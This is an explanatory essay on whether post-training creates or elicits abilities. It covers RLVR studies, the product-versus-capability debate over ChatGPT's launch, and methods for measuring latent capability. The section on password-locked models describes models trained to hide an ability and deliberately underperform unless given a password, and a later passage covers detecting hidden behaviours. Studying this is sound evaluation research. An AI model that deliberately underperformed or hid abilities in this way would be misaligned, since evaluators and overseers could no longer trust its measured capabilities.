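Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RLVR would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats a criticism that researchers often stop such training after a few hundred steps, too early for a model to discover much. ProRL, a 2025 study, reported that a model trained for much longer could solve problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many answers the researchers sampled.

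Training for longer doesn't always work. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a longer run led to a sudden drop in scores on competitive programming problems. The training penalised the model for drifting from a reference model, which was initially the original model. The researchers recovered by resetting the reference to the partly trained model.

Li and Liu's formula suggests why resets could matter so much. In the earlier example, one round of training raised the probability of a one-in-a-million solution to 0.015 per cent. If training then restarts from the new model, a second round raises it to about 2 per cent and a third to about 77 per cent. Each round only makes existing answers more likely, but the final model regularly produces a solution that would probably not appear in 10,000 samples from the base model, so under any realistic sampling budget, training has created an ability.

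The calculation assumes that the model writes the rare solution during training, because it can be rewarded only for solutions it writes. A one-in-a-million solution usually wouldn't appear during training.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model might also gain a new ability by combining old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. Post-training plausibly created this ability, although the model had already learned the individual functions.

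Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using expressions whose structure was new to them. The models remained weak at some structures, even ones that needed no more steps than those they had mastered.

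Other experiments have had less success in getting models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each, but nearly always failed when a problem required them to combine two. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not improve performance on chains of three to five calculations when the model had only practised single calculations, but helped a great deal once the supervised training included some chains of two. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

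*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a little supervised practice before reinforcement learning can have a large effect. The task was to apply four text operations in a row, such as rotating a string and changing its case. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent. Models that first practised combining operations under supervision reached about 40 per cent before reinforcement learning and about 50 per cent afterwards, with half as much training data.

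### An answer that depends on the base model

Qu argues that these findings seem contradictory because researchers have asked the same question about models in different states. *Primitives and Paths* proposes measuring, before post-training, how often the model produces a complete solution when sampled many times and whether it can carry out each step separately.

If the base model already produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning should mainly make them more common, as Yue and colleagues found. If the model can do every step but never combines them, it needs help combining them. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs to learn those first.

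To test this, Qu used three small language models and two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 52814 becomes 28145. G adds three to the first digit, so 52814 becomes 82814. The models learned both operations almost perfectly, and some also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined them. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of 150 new combined problems that each model solved before and after this training.

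| Model | Combined examples seen | One attempt | At least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| | 100 | 6 → 45 | 18 → 48 |
| | 300 | 75 → 99 | 89 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| | 100 | 5 → 31 | 7 → 32 |
| | 300 | 19 → 87 | 53 → 97 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 50 |
| | 100 | 55 → 98 | 63 → 99 |
| | 300 | 96 → 99 | 99 → 100 |

The two Qwen models had mastered both operations, but without combined examples they never produced a complete solution, so they earned no reward and learned nothing from reinforcement learning. After 100 combined examples they succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores even with 64 attempts. In these cases, it did more than make the models' usual successes more reliable.

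Gemma, the apparent exception, went from solving none of the 150 new problems to solving about half. But Qu found that before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough to learn from. Someone who had tested Gemma only on the new problems would have called the result creation, even though the six earlier successes might well justify calling it elicitation.

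The experiment also showed that testing each step separately can mislead. Some models learned G only from 300 combined examples. They could use it in complete solutions but scored almost zero when asked to do G alone.

The results clearly support the first of Qu's measurements, because reinforcement learning improved only the models that already succeeded occasionally. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish whether the second measurement improves predictions. The experiments also used tiny models and an artificial task with known steps, whereas people can break a real mathematical proof into steps in many ways.

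Some skills may be very hard to add after pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) describes an earlier experiment on a model that had seen only error-free mathematical solutions in pretraining and so had never learned to correct mistakes. Light fine-tuning could not teach it to do so. Training all its parameters worked only if the training lasted about as long as pretraining, which would no longer be post-training in any useful sense.

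### How far this applies to GPT-3.5

OpenAI has described using human demonstrations, ratings and RLHF to train the GPT-3.5 models, but not large-scale RLVR, so studies of RLVR are indirect evidence about ChatGPT. They still make it less likely that RLHF gave ChatGPT much new problem-solving ability. Rewarding correct answers mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, at least in runs of ordinary length, and RLHF rewards answers that people like, which is a weaker guide to correct reasoning.

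FeedME, the method behind `text-davinci-002`, is closer to pure elicitation. Part of its training data consisted of the models' own answers that labellers had given full marks. Training on these makes good answers more common, but a model could already write them. The data also included human demonstrations, which are a less clear case of elicitation because people may have written answers that the model would almost never have produced.

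ChatGPT's dialogue training raises the same uncertainty, because the trainers' conversations could have taught it skills the base model lacked. LIMA and URIAL suggest that a strong base model needs little help to behave like an assistant, but both used newer models than GPT-3.5. The LALA results point the other way, though the DeepSeek and Ministral models are newer still, and their developers' post-training may have been quite different from OpenAI's.

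The success of later reasoning models is also poor evidence about what was latent in GPT-3.5. RLVR works only if the model can already solve some of the training problems. GPT-3.5's base model solved two-thirds of GSM8K when given worked examples, so RLVR could probably have made it much more reliable at school mathematics. To judge whether RLVR could have worked on competition problems, researchers would need to know whether the model ever solved them in hundreds of attempts. Nobody appears to have published such a test before OpenAI withdrew the model.

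## The argument that product and access made the difference

The overhang argument treats ChatGPT's launch as the moment when people found out what OpenAI's models could do. Its main rival treats the launch as the moment when ordinary people could start using them. The rival argument has four premises:

1. Developers and researchers already knew about the abilities that impressed the public in ChatGPT.
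2. Few other people could use those abilities through an API, or wanted to.
3. ChatGPT removed several barriers at once: the price, the developer sign-up, the need to write careful prompts, and OpenAI's limits on what people could build.
4. The model had not improved enough to explain the jump in interest by itself.

Therefore, what jumped in November 2022 was mostly the use of AI and not its capability.

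Both sides rely on Leike's and Schulman's statements that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors. They disagree mainly about the first premise, and each may be right about different people. A start-up founder who had used GPT-3 since 2020 could have learned little from ChatGPT about what such models could do, while a schoolteacher learned a great deal.

Altman made a general version of the product argument in a talk to start-up founders, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware* (2025). He described a "product overhang", meaning that models could do far more than existing products used. He thought there would be a huge number of new things to build even if the models stopped improving.

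### The people who already had access

When OpenAI dropped the API waitlist in November 2021, it said that "tens of thousands of developers" were using the platform (*OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist*, 2021). With that many people experimenting, the first premise is plausible for most everyday uses of the models.

But few of those developers built successful businesses. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman said the only real businesses he could remember from the GPT-3 API were a few copywriting companies. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from company documents that OpenAI expected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022.

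The product argument is that a powerful model was stuck behind an interface that suited only programmers, but Altman's rough recollections suggest that access was not the only thing holding back use. He said that copywriting was the only thing GPT-3 did well enough to be worth paying for, and that by the time of GPT-3.5, developers could build a business in perhaps eight categories. The API was much the same, so most of that growth presumably came from better models.

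The evidence from the Playground is also mixed. Altman told Sequoia Capital that people loved talking to GPT-3 there even though it was "terrible at chat", which eventually led OpenAI to build ChatGPT. So people wanted a chatbot before there was a good one. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that OpenAI had discussed building a chatbot before it launched the API, and had held off because it didn't think the model was good enough.

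Few people outside the developer world seem to have known that the Playground existed. A week after ChatGPT's launch, Winters (2022) wrote in *The Playground is Open* that OpenAI had just made the Playground available to the general public, though developers had been able to sign up without a waitlist for a year. Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, and was writing about the risks of OpenAI's models. If he had missed the earlier opening, most people probably had too.

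### Why nobody else had built ChatGPT

Altman has said that OpenAI had the model for ChatGPT in its API for "10 months or something" before the launch, and that he thought someone else would build a chat product with it. He recalled that OpenAI kept encouraging developers to do so, but they "wouldn't quite do it". That timing, like Leike's "almost a year", fits InstructGPT better than any GPT-3.5 model. Still, if outside developers had a suitable model for most of a year and were free to build a chat product with it, the product must have been what was missing.

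OpenAI required developers to submit each application for review before it could go live, and asked, among other things, how open-ended it was. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described plans for a chatbot that could discuss anything. OpenAI replied that "today open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case". Another participant quoted the guidelines, which were slightly less strict. OpenAI occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation, but only with "extremely strong controls" on their topics and responses. A product as open-ended as ChatGPT could hardly have met that condition.

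The answer in another forum post, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, was a flat no, on the grounds that people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice. Kahn reported that within a day of ChatGPT's launch, a dermatologist at Stanford was asking it medical questions.

A third thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, shows how the rules affected developers and why OpenAI had them. One developer complained that a guideline change had prohibited their application halfway through development. Another participant had made a general-knowledge chatbot using GPT-3 with the content filters off. It gave good advice about where to go in Hawaii, then insisted that using a racist word was not racist. Some developers had already made rough private versions of something like ChatGPT, as the first premise requires.

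Two of these threads refer to OpenAI's "use case guidelines". According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company changed that name on 15 November 2021, so the discussions probably took place before then. According to the same changelog, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval on 25 October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications on 9 November. The changelog does not specify when the limits on chatbots ended. Even if they ended with the October change, an outside developer would have had only about five weeks to release a rival before ChatGPT came out.

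### The case of Project December

One developer did offer the public a GPT-3 chatbot. According to *The Jessica Simulation*, a San Francisco Chronicle article from July 2021, independent game designer Jason Rohrer opened a website called Project December in the summer of 2020, using a borrowed login for GPT-3's private beta test. He had discovered with GPT-2 that a model stayed coherent for longer if he kept each reply short, as in a chat. An account cost $5, and users could talk to ready-made characters or create their own from a sample line of speech and a short description.

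In 2020, someone with no technical training could already have a long and moving conversation with GPT-3 if somebody else had built a suitable web page. Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer in Canada, used old messages from his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, to create a chatbot that imitated her. He spent an hour on the description but did not have to code. His first conversation with it lasted ten hours.

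After the article appeared, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and OpenAI told him that the service did not follow its guidelines. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, OpenAI would let him continue only if he stopped users from creating their own characters, filtered out sensitive topics, and installed a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language. He refused, and in September 2021 OpenAI began to cut off his access to GPT-3 (Futurism, *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée*, 2021).

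Other developers who read about this had good reason not to attempt an open-ended chatbot. Altman's story is therefore better evidence that permission mattered than that outsiders failed to see a chat product's potential.

Cost would have deterred many small companies from offering a free chatbot built on OpenAI's models. Kahn reported that each interaction with ChatGPT cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing. At five cents each, ten interactions for each of a million users would cost $500,000. OpenAI, which was projecting a net loss of more than $500 million for 2022, could absorb that, but a small company paying OpenAI's prices for every piece of text probably could not.

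### Testers who were not impressed

Brockman told Kahn that beta testers had not taken to ChatGPT as OpenAI had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. This suggests that people had lacked more than free access to a chat page, since the testers had that access. OpenAI next tried specialised products, but these ran into trouble partly because it lacked the right data to train them.

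Brockman's remarks to Forbes, which Willison quoted, showed that OpenAI's staff were no more enthusiastic. Altman told Stratechery that the staff had got used to GPT-4, but that can't explain the reaction of outside testers who had never seen GPT-4.

*Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with the head of ChatGPT, offers a possible explanation. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone at once, without a waitlist, so millions of people looked for uses at the same time and shared what they found. Someone testing a chatbot alone has to think of uses for it, but in December 2022 a new user could copy an idea from a screenshot a friend had posted. If this is right, giving access to a crowd had an effect that giving it to a few testers could not have had.

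According to the same summary, anyone could have built a similar product with the API, so free access and a clean interface set ChatGPT apart. That claim doesn't account for OpenAI's restrictions, and Turley has an obvious interest in crediting the product he runs. The beta testers may also have used an earlier, worse version of the model, since OpenAI started work on ChatGPT in early 2022.

### Counting the users

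Kahn reported that more than a million people tried ChatGPT in its first five days. Comparing that figure with the tens of thousands of developers on the API a year earlier exaggerates the increase in users, because one developer could have thousands of customers, such as the players of AI Dungeon, who used GPT-3 without opening an OpenAI account. The million also includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once and never came back.

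Estimates of ChatGPT's user numbers in the following months differ widely. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) put the number at "5 million-plus", while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* mentioned estimates of 100 million in January 2023. The two may have counted different things, such as regular users and visitors to the site. Forbes also reported that overloaded servers were turning people away, so more people wanted to use ChatGPT than could get in.

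Even the lowest of these figures is large enough to support the claim that use jumped, but we can't infer the cause from any of them. Later figures are even less useful for identifying the cause. According to Sequoia Capital, more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by May 2025, but by then it ran on far better models.

### The model that came out two days earlier

`text-davinci-003` is the closest thing we have to ChatGPT without its ease of access. It had also gone through RLHF, but people could use it only through the API and the Playground.

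The new model was a clear improvement for anyone who didn't want to write elaborate prompts. Scale AI tested it against `text-davinci-002` by having both models sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. Without examples in the prompt, the new model's accuracy was more than 30 per cent higher. With four examples, it was slightly lower, at 87.2 per cent compared with 91.6. Its answers also tended to be about 65 per cent longer. The Decoder quotes Leike as saying that the new model scored higher on human preference "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

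The public hardly noticed the new model. Spencer (2022), who writes a technology newsletter, remarked that few publications had covered it. Another newsletter, Why Try AI, told readers they could try the model on OpenAI's platform until their free tokens ran out, or in a word processor called Lex, for which the writer had a few spare invitations. The same issue announced ChatGPT, which readers could use without an invitation or a token allowance.

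This contrast is the best evidence for the product argument, because access differed far more than the models' general ability did. Crowdworkers who compared short answers from `text-davinci-003` and a later version of ChatGPT only slightly preferred ChatGPT's. But `text-davinci-003` had been out for only two days when ChatGPT was released, which is too little time for any model to attract many users, and ChatGPT then drew most of the attention. ChatGPT had also been trained on dialogue, so it may have been much better over a whole conversation.

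A proper test would vary the model and the access separately. That gives four combinations:

| Model | Paid API | Free public chat page |
|---|---|---|
| Older tuned model, such as `text-davinci-002` | From March 2022: used by developers, little public notice | Never tried |
| Dialogue-tuned model | From March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous | ChatGPT, from 30 November 2022: more than a million users in five days |

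The most important combination is missing, because OpenAI did not put `text-davinci-002` on a free chat page in the spring of 2022. If it had, and millions of people had come, we would know that the dialogue training was not essential to ChatGPT's popularity. The training would deserve much more of the credit if only a few thousand enthusiasts had come.

Project December comes closest to filling the gap, but it used the original GPT-3, charged money, ended each conversation when the user's credits ran out, and told visitors almost nothing about what it was. Futurism reported that it got little public attention at first. Even after it became well known, an article in The Next Web (2021) called it a "silly little snake oil project". Its reception is weak evidence that a chat page alone was not enough, because a free and better-explained version might have done much better.

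The combination of a dialogue-tuned model and a paid API is not much more informative. Kahn reported that, as of mid-January 2023, OpenAI had only announced a waitlist for a commercial version of ChatGPT. When the API version arrived in March, developers were responding to ChatGPT's fame as well as to the model, so their interest can't show how the model would have done without that fame.

### Other companies' chatbots

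Free access to a chatbot probably wasn't enough to explain ChatGPT's success, because Meta had already released a free chatbot that never became popular. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page in August 2022. It was based on Meta's OPT model, trained for conversation, and had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. It attracted some press coverage, much of it about the odd and offensive things it wrote.

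BlenderBot 3 was probably less popular than ChatGPT because it was a worse model, but the two products also differed in other ways. Meta offered BlenderBot 3 only in the United States. It also designed it more for casual conversation than for writing essays or fixing computer code, so someone who wanted help with a cover letter had little reason to use it.

In November 2022, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model trained largely on scientific papers. Meta took it offline after three days, as Analytics Insight noted, following criticism that it wrote convincing nonsense about science. Galactica is a poor comparison for ChatGPT, though it is often treated as a failed rival, because it was a tool for scientific writing rather than a general chatbot and Meta withdrew it before it had much chance to gain users. ChatGPT also made things up. The two may have fared differently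 partly because Meta had promoted Galactica as an aid to science, where false statements matter more, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT as an early demonstration with a list of known faults.

Before ChatGPT came out, Google and Anthropic had capable chatbots that they chose not to release widely. Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that his conversations with LaMDA had persuaded him it was sentient. He was almost certainly wrong, but the episode suggests that LaMDA could hold an impressive conversation. Google let the public try it only in limited demonstrations until ChatGPT succeeded. Google then sped up its plans for a release, according to MIT Technology Review. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it in March 2023.

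These cases show that a good model has no public impact if its developer keeps it private, but not that LaMDA or Claude would have matched ChatGPT if their developers had released them first. ChatGPT was well established by the time the public could use either model. Altman acknowledged in The Singju Post that for a long time ChatGPT's only protection against competitors was that it was "the only product out in the market".

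### How much credit each factor deserves

Whether access or model quality looks more important depends on the comparison. Compared with `text-davinci-003`, a similar model with much narrower access, ChatGPT seems to have succeeded because it was free and open to everyone. Compared with BlenderBot 3, which was also free and easy to reach, it seems to have succeeded because its model was better. These conclusions are compatible if a popular chatbot needs both a good enough model and easy access.

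When two factors depend on each other like this, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose we somehow knew how many people would have used each of the four combinations in the table. The following numbers are invented:

| Model | Paid API | Free public chat page |
|---|---|---|
| Older tuned model | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dialogue-tuned model | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |

Going from the older model in the API to the new model on a free page adds 4.95 million users. If we open the free page first, access adds 950,000 users and the better model adds 4 million, so access accounts for about 19 per cent of the increase. If we improve the model first, that adds only 50,000 users and access then adds 4.9 million, or 99 per cent. We could average the two results and credit access with 59 per cent, but that would only be a convention for splitting the credit and wouldn't explain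 the cause any better. We can't do this calculation for ChatGPT, because one of the four numbers does not exist and another comes from after the launch.

It is also unclear what counts as access. The third premise lists prompting skill among the barriers that ChatGPT removed, but OpenAI removed that barrier mainly by training the model to respond well to ordinary requests, which is a change to the model. Turley apparently doesn't distinguish between the model and the product at all. *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* quotes him as saying, "The model is the product." If we count ease of prompting as part of the product, the product argument explains almost everything about ChatGPT's success, but only because we are then counting much of what post-training did as part of the product too.

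The argument is more informative if access means only price, sign-up and permission. In that form, it convincingly explains why ChatGPT reached millions of people while `text-davinci-003` reached mostly developers. It also explains why no outside company reached such a large audience first, since OpenAI's rules had largely prevented it. But access in this narrow sense probably would not have been enough with the GPT-3 of 2020, which OpenAI considered too weak for a chatbot. It is much harder to say whether it would have been enough with `text-davinci-002`.

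## Measuring capability that tests have not elicited

`text-davinci-002` and its base model might have scored much higher with better prompts or more attempts. Outside researchers can no longer test either model, but they have since studied newer ones to find out how much ability ordinary tests miss and how much effort it takes to bring it out.

### Scores that are too low or too high

If a model solves 40 out of 100 problems without lucky guesses, that score is a lower bound on what it could do on the same problems with better elicitation. It may have failed some of the others for reasons other than a lack of ability.

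*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from tests of agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. An agent capable of a task may still fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, or limits how many requests it can send.

The same score can also overstate how well the model would do on new problems. One cause is contamination, where test questions were in the training data. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a year. Any of those samples that a developer trains on are no longer a fair test.

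Training on similar tasks can also inflate a score, even if the test has not leaked. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough to be a benchmark is precise enough for developers to train on. In their example, always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting doctors' decisions.

Memorised answers can raise a model's score while a weak prompt lowers it. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 problems and solves 35 of the other 70 by reasoning. It scores 65 per cent, but we would expect only 50 per cent on new problems. If a better prompt would have let it solve 49 of those 70, it could score 70 per cent on new problems, so the original score was too low.

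### Elicitation methods, from cheap to expensive

Rewriting the prompt usually takes the least work. Kojima and colleagues raised the score of `text-davinci-002` on one arithmetic test by 61 points by adding five words to the prompt. But including the knowledge that a task requires starts to turn elicitation into teaching. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable elicitation, but pasting in a French–English dictionary effectively gives the model the ability.

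Worked examples are harder to classify, because they may only show the model what kind of answer to give or may teach it a method it didn't know. A tester can try examples from an unrelated task. If these help just as much, the original examples probably weren't teaching a method.

Sampling more answers takes more compute, but it can reveal rare successes without teaching the model anything, because the model's parameters stay the same and no new information goes into the prompt. As with any pass@k score, though, the result is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right.

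Tools and a better harness (the software that runs the model during a test) take more work to build. They can show that a model can plan and carry out a long task once it can run programs or keep notes. But a tool can also do the difficult part itself, as a calculator does in arithmetic. A tester can check for this by giving the same tools to a much weaker model and seeing whether it does equally well.

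Users of many recent models can also choose how long the model reasons before it acts. Longer reasoning mainly takes more computing time, and it adds no outside information unless the model can look things up as it works. It is therefore one of the cleaner forms of elicitation, although the developer may have had to train the model extensively to use the extra time well.

Fine-tuning tends to demand the most from the tester, who must be able to train the model and needs either good examples or a reliable way to mark answers. It can bring out abilities for which nobody has found the right prompt. It is also the method that makes it hardest to tell whether the model already had an ability or learned it during the fine-tuning, as the case of Codex showed.

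### Post-training compared with a new model

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared several of these methods on GPT-4. The 195 tasks, grouped into 12 families, included repairing faulty servers, copying a simple web game, answering hard science questions with web access and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

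METR's simplest agent could run system commands and Python programs. It succeeded 5 per cent of the time with GPT-4's base model and a demonstration in the prompt, and 30 per cent of the time with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023. METR attributed a gain of 26 percentage points, presumably calculated before rounding, to OpenAI's post-training.

METR then tried to improve the agent. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the agent's reasoning. In the most elaborate version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at each step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one. Together these changes raised the success rate from 30 to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Part of it may have come from the human raters' judgement rather than from GPT-4.

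On these tasks, moving up a generation from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent made about as much difference as OpenAI's post-training had. METR's own improvements made less difference.

Post-training had a large effect on the performance of METR's agent, but RLHF barely changed GPT-4's multiple-choice exam results. The agent had to write valid commands, read the results and continue for many steps, and small differences in reliability build up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will do so about 60 per cent of the time. Post-training could therefore have made GPT-4 a far better agent without adding much knowledge, which is compatible with the third premise of the overhang argument.

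METR may have overestimated the effect. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought better ones probably existed. It also selected some task families because an agent based on a later GPT-4 model had already succeeded at a few of them, which could exaggerate the differences between agents.

METR tried only some of the obvious techniques for improving agents, and it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. It tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once the model has been competently trained for agent tasks, but it still expected substantial room for improvement. More elaborate software did not always help. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

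### Models trained to hide an ability

METR could not tell how much of GPT-4's ability its agents had failed to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability that the researchers could measure.

For programming, the researchers trained a capable 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek to write good programs when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor programs of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. The score with the password showed what the model could do. The researchers then tried to bring out the ability without the password and measured how close they came to that score. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in programs.

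Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance. A single demonstration was often enough on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, probably because the model can learn much less from a one-letter answer. Demonstrations in one subject also restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked the subjects with different passwords.

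The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often remained far below their scores with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they saw.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which a tester can use without good demonstrations if they can tell whether an answer is right. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise programs. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that there were few correct solutions to reward. Qu later found the same obstacle in small models that never combined the skills they had learned.

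These results probably make elicitation look easier than it usually is. The researchers had trained the models specifically on each task before hiding the ability, and a password is a simple lock. When they trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. An ability that a model picked up incidentally during pretraining might be even harder to elicit.

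The experiments suggest a better way to test what GPT-3 could already do, by training it on only a few examples. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised training, enough that the training could have taught the model new abilities. If ten good answers had produced most of the improvement, it would have been much clearer that the ability was latent.

### Measuring how much a model learned

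Counting demonstrations is only a rough guide, since one long solution can contain more information than hundreds of single-letter answers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information itself. They note that a model with a latent ability and a model without the ability can have identical scores before fine-tuning. Their measure adds up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, just before learning from it, than the finished model predicts new answers:

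excess description length = sum over training examples of (error before training on the example − final error on new examples)

A model that guesses blindly among four options has an average error of 2 bits. Suppose two models both start there, and fine-tuning reduces the error of each to 0.2 bits. If the first model's error falls steadily over ten examples, its errors above that final level add up to about 9 bits. If the second model's error falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the sum is about 900 bits. The first model learned very little from the data, so it probably had most of the ability already.

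A low total number of bits doesn't prove that the ability was latent, because a single example can sometimes rule out many possible rules. A model may also improve quickly at first just by learning the format of the answers. Donoway and colleagues explain these cases with simplified models, but their theory doesn't specify how many bits separate elicitation from teaching.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a related method that restricts how much of the model can change. The tester trains a random fraction of the suspect model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and compares the result with training all of them. The tester repeats this on models of similar size that are unlikely to have the behaviour. If the suspect model can learn the behaviour by training a much smaller fraction of its parameters than the others need, it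 may well have had the behaviour before the finetuning.

### One model with two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent takes compared with people.

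OpenAI had criticised the benchmark's harness that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, which it calls compaction. On the public games, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

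OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later ran a similar comparison on Astra. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while its "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score (%) | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: score (%) | Provider Adapter: cost |
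|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, at different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap was 36 points. Longer reasoning greatly affected scores with the standard harness but hardly changed them with the other one. The better harness was also cheaper at every setting, so more effective elicitation does not always cost more.

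We can reasonably credit Astra with the ability to work out these games, because the adapter gave it no hints or game-playing tools and mainly kept it from losing its own work. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't solve puzzles. But the memory that made the high score possible belongs to the whole system, so a customer who connects Astra to software without that memory may get a result closer to the lower score.

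The 36 points count as latent capability if we treat the standard harness as ordinary use. But OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product, so the higher score may be closer to what their users ordinarily get.

A fair comparison between models has to use the same harness for each. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now reports both results, because it wants to know how models compare under the same minimal conditions and how well each does with the features its developer designed for it.

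With other harnesses, it is harder to tell how much of a score is due to the model. In a third setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and search programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help. Strands Agents, which makes an agent harness, claims that its software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. That comparison is fair only if both figures come from the same set of games. If developers refined a harness on those games, it might also contain some of their own understanding of how to win.

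### Tests in which people may help

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks are poorly suited to finding the most a model can do, because testers can't spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks or step in whenever an unrelated problem stops the agent. They recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one long task in a realistic setting, people may help it past incidental obstacles, and researchers study the records closely.

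In the first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to make a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

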